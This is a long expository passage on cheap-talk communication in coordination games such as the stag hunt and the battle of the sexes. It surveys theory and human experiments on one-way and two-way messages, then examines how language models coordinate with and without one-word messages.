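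With only two actions, this problem shrinks as the number of messages grows. In Kim and Sobel's game with *n* messages, a population that plays BAD when two players' messages match and GOOD otherwise averages 2 − 1/*n*, which is 1.5 with two messages and 1.9 with ten. *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap–Talk Coordination Games* (Banerjee and Weibull, 2000) studies a slightly weaker kind of stability, which requires only that no small group of newcomers does better. It shows that as the number of messages grows, the stable payoffs in two-action games cluster only around the efficient one, though some lower ones remain.

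Kim and Sobel avoid the difficulty by giving players fixed roles and having each player use one definite strategy. All the players in one role can then drift to the same word, which leaves the other words unused. When all players come from a single population, their result requires a spare message for each individual.

### Taking words at face value

The whistle in Robson's story could have been any noise, but to people who share a language, "let's hunt stag" already suggests a particular action. Crawford describes how Joseph Farrell built this into a model of the battle of the sexes. Both players simultaneously announce where they intend to go. If they name the same event, they take the announcements literally and go there. Otherwise, they ignore the announcements and try again. If the rounds run out without a match, they randomise as they would have without talking.

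With the payoffs used earlier, each player averages 0.67 without talk. With one round of talk, each names their own favourite four times in five, and the average rises to 0.93. A second round raises it to about 0.996. Further rounds bring it closer to 1 but never past it, because both players keep holding out for their favourite. A couple who tossed a coin and stuck to the result would average 1.5, so holding out loses the players most of what they could gain from talking.

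Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, extended this approach to all two-player games in which both players know the payoffs. The players make simultaneous proposals over many rounds, and if both propose the same equilibrium, they treat it as an agreement. Rabin's main result is that if the players are in equilibrium and talk for a long time, each gets at least as much as in the Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium that is worst for that player. A Nash equilibrium is Pareto-efficient if it can't be improved for one player without hurting the other.

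In the battle of the sexes, this floor is 1, the payoff a player gets from the other's preferred equilibrium. The stag hunt has only one Pareto-efficient equilibrium, so the floor there is the payoff from hunting stag together. Babbling is no longer possible, because the players can't treat matching proposals as noise. But Rabin rejects the stronger claims that talk always leads to a Nash equilibrium and that any equilibrium it leads to is efficient.

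### A very weak conscience

In *Language, Meaning and Games*, Demichelis and Weibull (2008) make the extra assumption about the speaker instead of the listener. Their players care about payoffs first, and prefer the strategy that involves less lying only when two strategies give exactly the same payoff. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, by analogy with alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. All players agree on what the messages mean. For each action, the language must contain a message that commits the speaker to it, such as "I will hunt stag whatever you say". It must also contain a message that promises nothing.

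If everyone says "stag" and then hunts rabbits, the population can't be in equilibrium under these assumptions, because a hunter could say "rabbits" instead, get the same 7 and avoid the lie. But two hunters who both say "I promise nothing" and hunt rabbits tell no lies, and neither gains by changing alone. The preference for honesty therefore doesn't remove the inefficient equilibrium by itself, but it guarantees that some message is always unused and available as a handshake.

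To see why, suppose the players were in equilibrium and used every message. Some of them would be saying "I promise nothing", which is never a lie. Every other message would have to be equally honest, or its users would switch. So everyone who says "stag" hunts stag, and everyone who says "rabbits" hunts rabbits, whatever they hear in reply. But a hunter who has said "stag" and hears "rabbits" would do better to hunt rabbits too, which contradicts equilibrium. At least one message must therefore be unused. The population can then drift towards tolerating that message, and newcomers can use it to recognise each other.

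Demichelis and Weibull prove that in symmetric two-player coordination games with a single best equilibrium, including Aumann's, only the efficient outcome is evolutionarily stable.

The result doesn't require people to be truthful. In one of the paper's examples, two friends always say "let us meet at the bad restaurant" as a joke and then both go to the good one. Neither can drop the joke alone, because the other would be confused by any other message and go to the bad restaurant. *Meaningful Talk*, a later paper on the same question, objects that a speaker's cost of lying does not by itself capture the informative role of natural language. The restaurant example fits this objection, since the listener has to know about the joke.

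### Heller's objection

Heller wrote his three-action example as a comment on this theorem, and argues that honesty does not produce the result. Suppose players have a small, fixed dislike of lying, equivalent to losing 0.1 in payoff per lie, so that a slightly higher payoff can make up for a lie. The four messages are "*a*", "*b*", "*c*" and one that promises nothing. The population can still play *c* after a match and *b* otherwise. Players only adjust how often they send each message, as these frequencies calculated from Heller's equations show.

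| Message | How often its sender lies | How often players send it |
|---|---|---|
| **Promises nothing** | Never | 30% |
| **"*b*"** | When the messages match | 27% |
| **"*c*"** | When the messages differ | 22% |
| **"*a*"** | Always | 20% |

The message "*a*" is always a lie, but because it is rarer, its senders meet a matching message less often and earn slightly more, which offsets the cost of lying. All four messages remain in use, so newcomers have no unused message to serve as a handshake, and players still average about 1.74 before the cost of lying. Heller shows that every stable strategy of the ordinary cheap-talk game survives small lying costs in this way.

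The lexicographic version rules this out only because it allows no trade-off between payoff and honesty. Any other tie-breaker would have the same effect. In Heller's example, players would drop a message just because it is slightly harder to pronounce than another. It seems unlikely that anyone's dislike of lying is infinitely small compared with every other motive, so I think the theorem supports honesty less than it first appears to.

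Heller's result is about a weak preference for honesty, but a stronger one would remove Aumann's objection. In Aumann's game, a rabbit hunter gains 1 point from a successful lie (8 instead of 7). A hunter who would give up more than 1 point to avoid lying therefore has no reason to say "stag" before hunting rabbits. Demichelis and Weibull cite an experiment by Uri Gneezy in which the average person preferred not to lie when the lie gained them little and cost the other person a lot. They also cite a reanalysis by Hurkens and Kartik, who found that Gneezy's data fit equally well with the simpler explanation that some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they benefit.

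### Reasoning one or two steps ahead

Evolutionary models describe where a population ends up after long experience. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2010) instead uses a level-*k* model to study inexperienced players. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player does what is best against level 0, a level-2 player does what is best against level 1, and so on. In this paper, the level-0 player picks an action at random and, if asked to speak, announces it truthfully. Level-0 players don't have to exist, as long as other players imagine them.

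In the stag hunt with a hare payoff of 8 and no messages, a level-1 hunter expects a partner who chooses at random and therefore picks hare, the risk-dominant action. A level-2 hunter expects a partner who picks hare and so picks it too, as do hunters at every higher level.

When one of the two hunters can speak, a level-1 listener assumes that the speaker is at level 0 and therefore means what they say, so the listener hunts stag after hearing "stag". A level-2 speaker expects a level-1 listener. After saying "stag", the speaker gets 10 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting hare, so the speaker announces stag and keeps the promise. In Aumann's game the corresponding payoffs are 9 and 8, so the speaker keeps the promise there too.

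Aumann's problem returns when the speaker has some doubt about whether the listener will follow the message. Suppose a speaker in Aumann's game thinks the listener will follow it with probability *q* and otherwise choose at random. After "stag", the listener hunts stag with probability (1 + *q*)/2. Hunting stag is worthwhile for the speaker only if this exceeds 7/8, so *q* has to exceed 3/4. A less confident speaker hunts rabbits but still says "stag", because the payoff from rabbits is higher when the listener hunts stag. In the game with hare at 8, a doubtful speaker would also play safe but would gain nothing by lying about it. This resembles the Manchester results, where announcements of the risky action were far less reliable in the game with Aumann's incentives.

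Ellingsen and Östling find that in symmetric games with two players and two actions, one-way messages never make coordination on a Nash equilibrium less likely, although they sometimes lower average payoffs. *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, by Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström, later tested one-way messages in eight games with human players, who used them both to coordinate and to deceive. Together, Nash equilibrium and a related model of limited reasoning explained many of the patterns, but they explained the behaviour of sophisticated senders particularly poorly.

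### Preferences the other player can't see

In all of these models, each player knows what the other wants. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2022) drops that assumption. Two players each choose left or right and get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose right, each player gets their own private value *u*, between 0 and 1. If both choose left, each gets 1 − *u*. This is roughly the position of two pedestrians trying to pass each other when each knows which way they want to turn afterwards but not which way the other does.

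Heller and Kuzmics call an equilibrium communication-proof if, once the players have exchanged messages and learned what they can from them, a further chance to talk would not let them move to another equilibrium that is better for both. They prove that an equilibrium passes this test exactly when it has the following properties:

- The players always coordinate.
- If both prefer the same side, they choose it.
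- Their messages reveal which side each prefers, but nothing about how strongly.

Babbling fails the test because players who ignore each other's messages sometimes collide, and another conversation could prevent that. The test also rules out equilibria in which players reveal how much they care but collide often as a result.

Players can end up with a lower total payoff when they don't say how strong their preferences are. Suppose one player has a *u* of 0.9 and the other 0.4. Going right would give them 1.3 in total and going left only 0.7, but they may still go left because their messages don't distinguish a strong preference from a mild one.

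A single yes-or-no signal from each player is enough to reach such an equilibrium. Heller and Kuzmics point to the American spectrum auctions of 1997, where firms used the last digits of their bids to tell each other which regions they wanted and so avoided competing. The outcome was efficient for the firms, at the expense of the seller.

The theorem does not cover every stag hunt. In the extended version of the paper (2021), Heller and Kuzmics show that the theorem holds for more general payoffs if each player's preferred equilibrium is also risk-dominant. Without that condition, equilibria in which players sometimes fail to coordinate can also be communication-proof. A stag hunt meets the condition with a safe payoff of 3 but not with a safe payoff of 8.

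### What carries over to language models

These theorists were writing about people and animals, so applying their assumptions to language models is a matter of inference.

The assumption of a shared language looks the safest. A model trained on human text can read "stag" as a statement of intent in the first round, without the long drift through which words acquire a use in Kim and Sobel's populations. That makes Farrell's and Rabin's literal reading a plausible starting point, though a model can understand a promise and still not believe it. Two models may also share a language only in part. They might agree on what "I will hunt stag" means but differ on how firm a commitment "let's aim for stag" is. *Meaning in Communication Games* (Blume, 2022) offers a way to represent degrees of shared language. Rabin's guarantee also depends on long negotiations, whereas each model in the four-player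 stag hunts sends one word per round.

The evolutionary argument is harder to apply to language models. Their weights stay fixed between rounds in these experiments, so nothing like Kim and Sobel's replacement of strategies happens during a game. It could happen over a longer period if developers kept the models or prompts that scored well with others and discarded the rest. Open-ended text would then leave plenty of unused messages that could serve as a handshake, while a short fixed list might not.

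In level-*k* reasoning, a model's response to an announcement depends on what it assumes about the simplest possible partner. If it assumes that others do what they say unless they have a reason not to, a single announcement may be enough for coordination. Instructions can weaken that assumption. For instance, the action prompt in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment raises the possibility that the other players' words are a trick.

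Private preferences would matter most for agents that act for different users, each knowing only what its own user wants. Heller and Kuzmics's result suggests that if no option is much riskier than another, one word from each agent, naming the option it prefers, could be enough for them to coordinate.

Unlike a shared language, a preference for honesty can't be taken for granted. Human text contains both kept and broken promises, and later training may push a model in either direction, so researchers have to measure how it behaves. How strong a preference they can infer depends on the game. In the four-player stag hunt, a lie gains nothing, so honesty could reflect no more than the tie-breaking preference in Demichelis and Weibull's theorem. In Lorè and colleagues' two-player stag hunt, a model that plays safe and truthfully says so gives up a possible gain, which would suggest a stronger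 preference.

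## One speaker or several: one-way and two-way messages

In Charness's experiment in Barcelona, one player in each pair could send a message, while in Clark and colleagues' experiment in Manchester, both could. This difference may help explain why people playing Aumann's game did so much better in Barcelona. Adding a second speaker doesn't always help, because the second can contradict the first as well as support them.

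### Giving way and giving reassurance

The couple must choose between the opera and the prize fight. If only one of them can speak, "I'm going to the opera" settles the matter, because the listener would rather follow than go to the fight alone. If both speak at once, each is tempted to name their own favourite, and if they both do, they learn only that they disagree.

In Farrell's 1988 theory, listeners believe a suggestion that everyone would want to follow. According to Crawford, the theory predicts that a single speaker will get the best payoff they could reasonably hope for, provided some equilibrium offers it. In the battle of the sexes, the speaker would get 2 and the listener 1.

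In the stag hunt, hunting stag together gives both hunters 10, so one speaker should be enough. A second speaker could still help, because a hunter who has said "stag" and heard nothing back can't tell whether the partner believed it. Hunting hare gives 8, so going after the stag is worthwhile only if the hunter is more than 80% sure that the partner believed the message. If the partner also says "stag", each hunter has both made a promise and received one.

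Crawford concluded from the experiments available in 1998 that one-way messages are better for breaking symmetry and two-way messages are better for reassurance. Ellingsen and Östling explain the reassurance result with their level-*k* model. In this model, a player who reasons only one step ahead chooses the safe action when they are the only speaker, but chooses the risky one after their partner promises to do the same.

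### One speaker in a conflict

The evidence on symmetry-breaking comes mainly from *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989), which compared silence with three kinds of talk: a message from one player, a single exchange of messages, and three exchanges in a row. In each message, the sender named the action they planned to take.

With one speaker, pairs coordinated 95% of the time, almost always on the speaker's preferred outcome. When both players sent messages, they coordinated 55% of the time after one exchange and 63% after three. Without messages, the rate was 41% according to Crawford's survey and 48% according to Ellingsen and Östling. If the higher figure is right, a single exchange raised coordination by only 7 percentage points.

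When only one player could speak, just 2% of speakers offered to go along with the partner's favourite. Players could also stay silent, and 27% did so when both could speak, compared with 5% when only one could. Staying silent while the partner speaks may have been a way of giving in, since it leaves the pair with one proposal instead of two.

Farrell's model of repeated announcements, described in the previous section, predicts this kind of disappointing improvement. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, couples who behave as the model assumes end up together 44% of the time without talk and 62% of the time after one exchange. More talk never raises this above 67%. If a player's favourite is worth 3 instead of 2, the maximum falls to 50%, because both players have more reason to hold out for their own favourite. Crawford judges the experimental results very close to Farrell's predictions.

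One-way messages don't settle every conflict this well. *Communication in Games*, Agranov's survey of later experiments, describes John Duffy and Nick Feltovich's test of one-way messages in the game of chicken. Each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way, and the worst outcome is that both stand firm. Pairs reached an equilibrium 48% of the time without messages and 53% with them.

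More coordination may not be desirable in chicken. Suppose that when one player stands firm and the other gives way, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1, and that when both give way, each gets 2.5. A speaker who always prevails brings the pair to an equilibrium every time, with an average payoff of 2 per player. The average would be higher if both gave way, although that outcome isn't stable.

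A suggestion can also come from someone outside the game. Crawford reports an experiment by John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio in which players could not talk but heard a public, non-binding suggestion about which equilibrium to play. When three equilibria were equally good and treated both players alike, suggesting one of them raised coordination from 40% to 98%. Players followed suggestions to play an inefficient equilibrium only 17–25% of the time, and suggestions to play an unfair one 16% of the time.

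### Two speakers in the stag hunt

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) reported the reverse order in the stag hunt where hare has a payoff of 8. Pairs almost never reached the efficient equilibrium without messages, but they reached it 53% of the time when one player sent a message and 91% of the time when both did.

Crawford's view that two speakers reassure best rests on this comparison. But even in the 1992 study, two-way messages had the advantage in only one type of game. In games that also had a cooperative strategy, one-way messages made the efficient equilibrium more common, while two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

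In most later stag hunt experiments, one-way messages have worked better than two-way messages. Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005), in *Communication and Efficiency in Coordination Game Experiments*, used somewhat different payoffs and found the opposite order, as did Agranov's 2024 stag hunt study. The table also includes experiments that tested only one kind of talk, such as Duffy and Feltovich's stag hunt. Each figure is the share of pairs that reached the efficient equilibrium.

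| Stag hunt experiment | Silence | One speaker | Two speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooper and colleagues, 1992** | 0% | 53% | 91% |
| **Clark and colleagues, Game I** | 2% | | 70% |
| **Clark and colleagues, Game II** | 5.5% | | 18.5% |
| **Charness, three Aumann-type games** | 16% | 86% | |
| **Duffy and Feltovich** | 61% | 84% | |
| **Burton and colleagues** | | 52% | 34% |
| **Agranov, both players gain** | 20% | 90% | 51% |
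| **Agranov, one player gains** | 2% | 27% | 28% |

Comparing rows is risky because the payoffs, procedures and participants differ. Three of the experiments compared one-way and two-way messages in the same game with gains for both players, and one-way messages did better in two of them. In Agranov's survey, one-way messages are also highly effective in stag hunts of this kind, while the results of two-way messages vary more from study to study.

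### Why a second voice can hurt

The disagreement makes more sense after separating two steps. Somebody has to propose the risky action, and then both players have to take it. Let *q* be the chance that a player who may speak proposes the risky action, and suppose pairs take the risk only if everyone who spoke proposed it. With one speaker, the chance of reaching the efficient equilibrium is

*q* × (chance that both follow a single proposal)

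With two speakers who write their messages independently, it is

*q*² × (chance that both follow two matching proposals)

A second proposal should make people more willing to follow, which is the reassurance Crawford had in mind, but it also gives the plan another chance to fail. If *q* is 0.8, only 64% of pairs make two matching proposals. Even if all of those pairs then took the risk, a lone speaker would do better if pairs followed a single proposal more than 80% of the time.

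In Agranov's game with gains for both players, when only one player could speak, 92% of speakers proposed the efficient equilibrium. Sender and receiver then acted on that message in at least 98% of cases, which left very little doubt for a second speaker to remove. When both could speak, only 62% of pairs sent two efficient proposals, and players took the risk only after both sending and receiving one. The efficient equilibrium was reached by 51% of pairs, so roughly one in six of the pairs that had agreed on it failed to reach it.

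In Clark and colleagues' Game I, players who had announced the safe action but heard their partner announce the risky one chose the risky action only 20% of the time. Their caution was reasonable, because 72% of players who had announced the risky action and heard the safe one switched to the safe action. In Charness's one-way sessions, by contrast, receivers who heard a risky announcement nearly always chose the risky action, having sent no message that might have discouraged the sender from doing so.

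People learned to propose the risky action. Across the Manchester sessions with Games I and II, the share of announcements proposing it rose from 66% in the first round to 88% in the fourth and then stayed there. If partners chose their messages independently, the share of pairs in which both proposed it rose from 44% to 77%. So two-way talk may look worse in a single encounter than among people who have had a few rounds of practice.

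In Burton and colleagues' study, most people announced the risky action and took it if the other player had announced it too. But a significant minority misrepresented what they intended to do, and in some sessions players settled into announcing the risky action and then playing safe. Results in this study and the 1992 one varied a good deal between sessions, which Ellingsen and Östling take as a sign that differences in early rounds carry over into later ones.

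That is also a reason not to rely too heavily on Agranov's percentages. The study recruited 136 people online, about 20 for each of six treatments. They played 15 rounds with changing partners, and the reported rates come from the last five. A few hesitant people in one group could have noticeably changed its rate. The gap between 90% and 51% is large, but it doesn't show that one speaker is always better in a stag hunt.

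### When only one player gains

Agranov's second game falls between the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes. In the first game, both players got 7 in the safe equilibrium and 9 in the efficient one. In the second, the payoffs in the efficient equilibrium still totaled 18, but player A got 7 and player B got 11. Player A therefore had nothing to gain from moving from the safe equilibrium to the efficient one, and would take on some risk by trying.

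Pairs reached the efficient equilibrium only slightly more than a quarter of the time with either one speaker or two. Agranov measures the effect of talk as the share of the remaining failures it removes. When both players gained, talk removed 88% of these failures with one speaker and 39% with two. When one player gained, it removed only about a quarter, whoever spoke.

The problem was mostly what people proposed. Lone speakers and their listeners still followed the messages at least 80% of the time, but less than half of the messages suggested the efficient equilibrium. Player B, who stood to gain from it, proposed it in 38% of messages, compared with 48% for player A. Agranov attributes the low rates to players' concern about the inequality. Player B may have been reluctant to ask for a favour or may have expected a refusal, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

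Changing the number of speakers therefore did not help a plan that few people wanted to propose. Agranov suggests testing a milder version in which player A gets 7.1 and player B gets 10.9. That would show whether people object to the unequal split itself or only to taking a risk for no gain. Free conversation might also help, since a fixed message such as "I intend to play Right" doesn't let the speaker explain or apologize.

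### When players don't know how much the other minds

In all of these games, the players know each other's payoffs. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the battle of the sexes in which players lack part of that knowledge. One of their examples is a research team whose members all know who prefers R and who prefers Stata for statistics, but not how much each person would mind using the other program.

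In the experiment, each player got 1 if the pair coordinated on that player's favourite and nothing if they failed to coordinate. If they coordinated on the partner's favourite, the player got either 0.65 (with 60% probability) or 0.90, and only that player knew which. Before choosing, players could announce this value, truthfully or not. The total payoff is highest when the player who loses less gives way, so a player with 0.90 should usually defer to one with 0.65.

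A self-interested player who is the only speaker has a reason to lie. A player whose value is 0.90 can claim it is 0.65, get their own way and receive 1. Standard theory therefore predicts that one-way messages will convey nothing useful. When both players speak, honesty can be an equilibrium with these payoffs. If the announced values differ, the player with the higher value gives way. If they are the same, the players have no agreed way to choose, so they randomise and fail to coordinate about half the time.

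Cabrales and colleagues tested this with 144 students at the University of York, who played 20 rounds with changing partners. The students announced their true value 81% of the time with one speaker and 78% with two. Pairs coordinated 69% of the time with one speaker, 63% with two and 52% with none.

With two honest speakers, the results were close to the theory. When the values differed, 77% of pairs chose the option that cost them less in total. When the values were the same, 52% coordinated. With one speaker, pairs usually chose the speaker's favourite option after an announcement of 0.65 and the listener's after an announcement of 0.90, a pattern that standard theory rules out.

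The students were paid £1 per point, so a speaker with the higher value could gain only 10 pence by lying successfully. Cabrales and colleagues note that even a small dislike of lying would keep such a speaker honest. The lies also don't look very calculated. Speakers with the higher value, who could gain from a lie, lied 21% of the time, while those with the lower value lied 18% of the time, although claiming 0.90 could cost them 35 pence. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what people would do if a lie were worth more.

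Most of the predicted gain from one-way talk comes from having one player's message decide the outcome, and honesty accounts for only a small part. If every lone speaker told the truth and both players acted on it, each would average 0.905 per round, against about 0.67 in the honest two-way equilibrium. If every speaker claimed 0.65 and got their way, the average would still be 0.875.

In the laboratory, the gain was much smaller than predicted. The difference in coordination between one and two speakers was statistically significant only in the last five rounds, and then only weakly. The difference in payoffs was clearer, particularly in the second half of the experiment. Both one-way and two-way messages did better than no communication.

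Agranov's survey describes a similar game in which people were less honest. In this experiment by Hu and colleagues (2020), a battle of the sexes with private information, players tended to exaggerate how much they cared. Talk still helped, and free conversation raised coordination to 85%.

### More than two players

Adding players makes unanimity harder to reach. Even if each player independently proposes the risky action 90% of the time, all ten members of a group will propose it only 35% of the time.

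But leaving some players out of the conversation can be harmful in the weakest-link game, where a single low choice reduces everyone's payoff. In Ellingsen and Östling's model, players reach the highest effort if all of them speak and all reason at least two steps ahead. The argument fails if even one player can't send a message, because the others must guess what that player will do. Ellingsen and Östling quote Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber, who conclude in a summary of the laboratory evidence that in large groups "players must all send messages and have public knowledge of messages."

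Agranov's survey is more cautious. In some experiments on the weakest-link game, one player was appointed to speak for the group, while in others everyone could speak. These experiments differ in too many other ways to show which arrangement works better.

When group members want different things, a lone speaker tends to act in their own interest. In the volunteer's dilemma, one member has to do a costly task, and everyone is worse off if nobody does it. Agranov describes an experiment with groups of three in which one member could announce whether they would volunteer. Most speakers announced that they wouldn't, and one of the other two then usually volunteered. Groups got a volunteer more often, but only the speakers benefited.

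### Messages that answer each other

In the two-way experiments described here, each player writes before seeing the other's message. Ellingsen and Östling acknowledge that this may look artificial, but defend it partly as a way to represent conversations in which both the first and the last speaker have some influence. In an ordinary conversation, however, the second speaker has heard the first and can answer.

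Letting one hunter reply to the other could combine the advantages of one speaker and two. If the first says "stag", the second can agree, which reassures the first. Suppose a hunter who has heard no message proposes stag 80% of the time, and one who has just heard "stag" does so 95% of the time (an illustrative figure). Then both propose stag in 76% of pairs, compared with 64% if they send their messages simultaneously. The drawback is that the first speaker matters more, because a second hunter who hears "hare" has little reason to hold out for stag.

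In the battle of the sexes, the second speaker can accept the first speaker's proposal, which produces the same result as one-way talk, or propose the other event. Conflicting proposals leave the players without an agreed event, unless both think the first proposal decides it or both think the last one does.

Clark and colleagues suggested that sequential announcements might work better than simultaneous ones because they could prevent contradictory pairs of messages, but they did not test this. The three-round version of the 1989 experiment partly tests the idea. Players sent messages simultaneously within each round, but from the second round on they could react to earlier messages. That improved coordination from 55% to 63%, still far below the 95% with one speaker.

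People may also turn a two-way channel into a one-way channel. *Speech Is Silver, Silence Is Golden* (2013) reports a coordination experiment in which players could wait for each other to speak. When messages were free, they didn't wait. When messages cost something, players held back in the hope that the other would pay, and far more games had one message or none. Messages that cost something are not cheap talk in the strict sense, but the experiment shows that fewer players can end up speaking than are allowed to.

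With more than two players, a common compromise between one-way and two-way talk is a round-robin, in which players announce their intentions one after another. Researchers have used it with language models in the weakest-link game. The first speaker has heard no one, but each later speaker has heard everyone before them and may influence anyone still to speak. A round-robin is therefore neither one-way talk nor two-way talk of the kind in these experiments. If everyone announces the same number, they may all have wanted it from the start, or most of them may have copied the first speaker.

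### The comparison to run on language models

In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, each of the four models sends a one-word message before seeing any of the others'. Because the study compares this only with no communication, it can show whether messages help, but it can't separate the effect of hearing a proposal from the effect of hearing everyone agree to it.

A test that separates them would give the same models the same stag hunt under four arrangements: silence, one speaker chosen at random, simultaneous messages from everyone, and messages in turn. Every player would need to know who could speak and who would hear the message. The instructions should otherwise be identical, so that a hint about coordination doesn't appear only when models can talk. A safe payoff of 8 would be more informative than one of 3, because people rarely choose stag in silence at that payoff, which leaves plenty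 of room for messages to help. The experimenters should also record separately how often models propose stag and how often they follow a proposal, since two-way talk can fail at either step.

Running a battle of the sexes alongside the stag hunt would test whether the advantage of a single speaker is larger when interests conflict, as the human results suggest. Identical copies of one model could behave quite differently from people in this game. If two copies receive the same instructions, each written from its own point of view, and the temperature is near zero, both will almost certainly insist on their own favourite if either does. Further rounds of simultaneous messages are likely to repeat the clash. Two people might eventually break the tie by chance, but the copies would need some difference between them, such as player numbers or the right to speak alone. In the stag hunt the same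 similarity would help, because two copies with equivalent instructions will usually make the same proposal.

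## Language models in the stag hunt, with and without a message

Messages can improve coordination only if models sometimes fail to coordinate without them, and the failure rate varies greatly with the game, the models and the number of players.

### Agents that have never met

In zero-shot coordination, separately built agents have to act together at their first meeting, without having practised or agreed on a plan. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on nine small games in which both players always receive the same reward. Some models chose each move from a description of the game, while others wrote a program to play it.

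In the game they analysed most closely, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, both for free, or she can pay 5 to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal and the pair ends up with 5. (Either player can also end the game for a point or less.)

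The light is a free message with no agreed meaning. The pair earns 10 whether both take "on" to mean cat or both take it to mean dog. If Alice signals and Bob reads the light as she intended with probability *m*, their average reward is 20*m* − 10. This beats the certain 5 from removing the wall only if *m* is above 0.75. Two strangers have no reason to be that confident, so Alice should remove the wall.

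Many models signalled anyway. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 and scored zero or less in 9% of games, while two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and scored zero or less in 53%. In one game between different models, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and reasoned that neither meaning was inherently better, so it chose "on" for cat as the usual convention. GPT-5.2 played Bob and decided that the natural convention was "on" for dog.

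When Hayler and colleagues then told the models that they were playing with an identical copy of themselves, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, even though a copy should find the same convention natural. The rest of the time, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

More capable models were not reliably better. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, both fairly small, nearly always removed the wall. Among newer and much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in at most 11% of trials. Between the low and high reasoning settings, the rate rose from 0% to 74% for Claude Opus 5 and from 26% to 49% for Grok 4.5.

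Another of the games comes closer to the choice between a better and a worse equilibrium. Two players have to pick the same lever. One lever pays 1.01, more than any other, and a different lever is marked with a big red arrow. Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while those written by Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the best-paying lever. Each choice makes sense if the partner makes it too, but a mixed pair would fail, which a one-word message beforehand could prevent.

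Hayler and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require agents to communicate. Developers would agree on a short text for their agents' prompts, telling the agents to avoid actions that rely on an arbitrary convention. With this text, all sixteen pairings of four models earned the safe payoff of 5 in every game. The text can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round variant where players can build up a convention over the rounds, it cut the score of two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast from 95.8 to 50, which they could get by playing safe in every round.

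Models do better with strangers when they can practise first. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had models write their strategies as programs and improve them by playing against themselves. These agents achieved the best results so far with unseen partners on two standard benchmarks, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. When given a written description of the conventions human players use in the card game Hanabi, they also beat earlier methods when paired with an existing bot. Language models can therefore coordinate with strangers in some games, despite their failures in the cat-and-dog game.

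### Four models and one word

In the silent condition of Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, each model has to judge whether three others will take a risk at the same time. In the other condition, each model first broadcasts one word. The signal is unambiguous because the word "stag" already has a clear meaning.

The players were the open-weight models Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Each game lasted three rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou used groups with one model from each of the four families and groups with two models from each of two families.

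The published paper, presented at the language-technology conference EACL in March 2026, reports that the message raised cooperation in mixed groups from 0% to 48.3%. In the groups made up of pairs, cooperation fell slightly, from 52.2% to 50.0%. On these figures, the message moves mixed groups about halfway to the efficient outcome but doesn't help models that have a relative in the group.

A preprint version of the same paper gives very different figures for the conditions with messages.

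| Group | Silence, both versions | With a message, EACL version | With a message, preprint version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four different families** | 0% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| **Two same-family pairs** | 52.2% | 50.0% | 100% |

The figures without messages are the same in both versions, but each figure with messages is half as large in the EACL version, most likely because the two versions count responses differently. In a round with communication, each model responds twice, once with a word and once with an action. If stag choices are divided by all responses, a group that always hunts stag gets a cooperation rate of 50%.

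The payoffs support the higher figures. With messages, players in the same-family groups earned an average of 30.0 points over three rounds, with no variation. The maximum is 10 points a round, which a player can get only when all four hunt stag, so these groups must have hunted stag in every round. This explains how the EACL version can combine perfect coordination with a cooperation rate of 50%.

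Three months after the EACL paper appeared, the follow-up on false messages and restricted networks by El Mir and colleagues, including Lahlou, also cited 96.7%. Its baseline, in which no player was set up to deceive, is close to a replication, with the same four models at temperature 0 but five rounds instead of three. Models chose stag 89% of the time, and all four chose it in 77% of rounds. Over the first three rounds, the length of the original game, the individual rate averaged about 92%. That would be hard to reconcile with a true rate of 48.3% in the original.

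When each agent sent one word, mixed groups went from never cooperating to nearly always cooperating, and same-family groups went from cooperating about half the time to always cooperating. "Stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Some models tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt". Madmoun and Lahlou judge these words less effective because they don't name the action.

### How sure a model has to be

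The study's appendix confirms the payoffs of 10, 3 and 0, so the threshold worked out earlier applies. If the other three models decide independently, hunting stag is the better choice only when each of them is more than about 67% likely to do the same. A model that puts that chance at one half expects only 1.25 points from hunting stag. Suppose it then hears all three say "stag", and that models intending to hunt stag always say this, while those intending to hunt hare say it a fraction *f* of the time. Each of the others is then 1/(1 + *f*) likely to hunt stag, so the announcements are worth acting on as long as *f* is below about 0.49.

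Independence is a strong assumption for models that share training data or a developer. If the other three always made the same choice as each other, the probability that they would hunt stag would only have to exceed 0.3. A group of closely related models could therefore reasonably hunt stag with much less confidence in each member than independent models would need.

The silent same-family groups do seem to have moved together. Their players earned an average of 17.9 points over three rounds, or 5.97 a round. Since a hare hunter always gets 3 and a stag hunter gets 10 or nothing,

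average payoff = 10 × (share of rounds in which all four hunt stag) + 3 × (share of choices that are hare)

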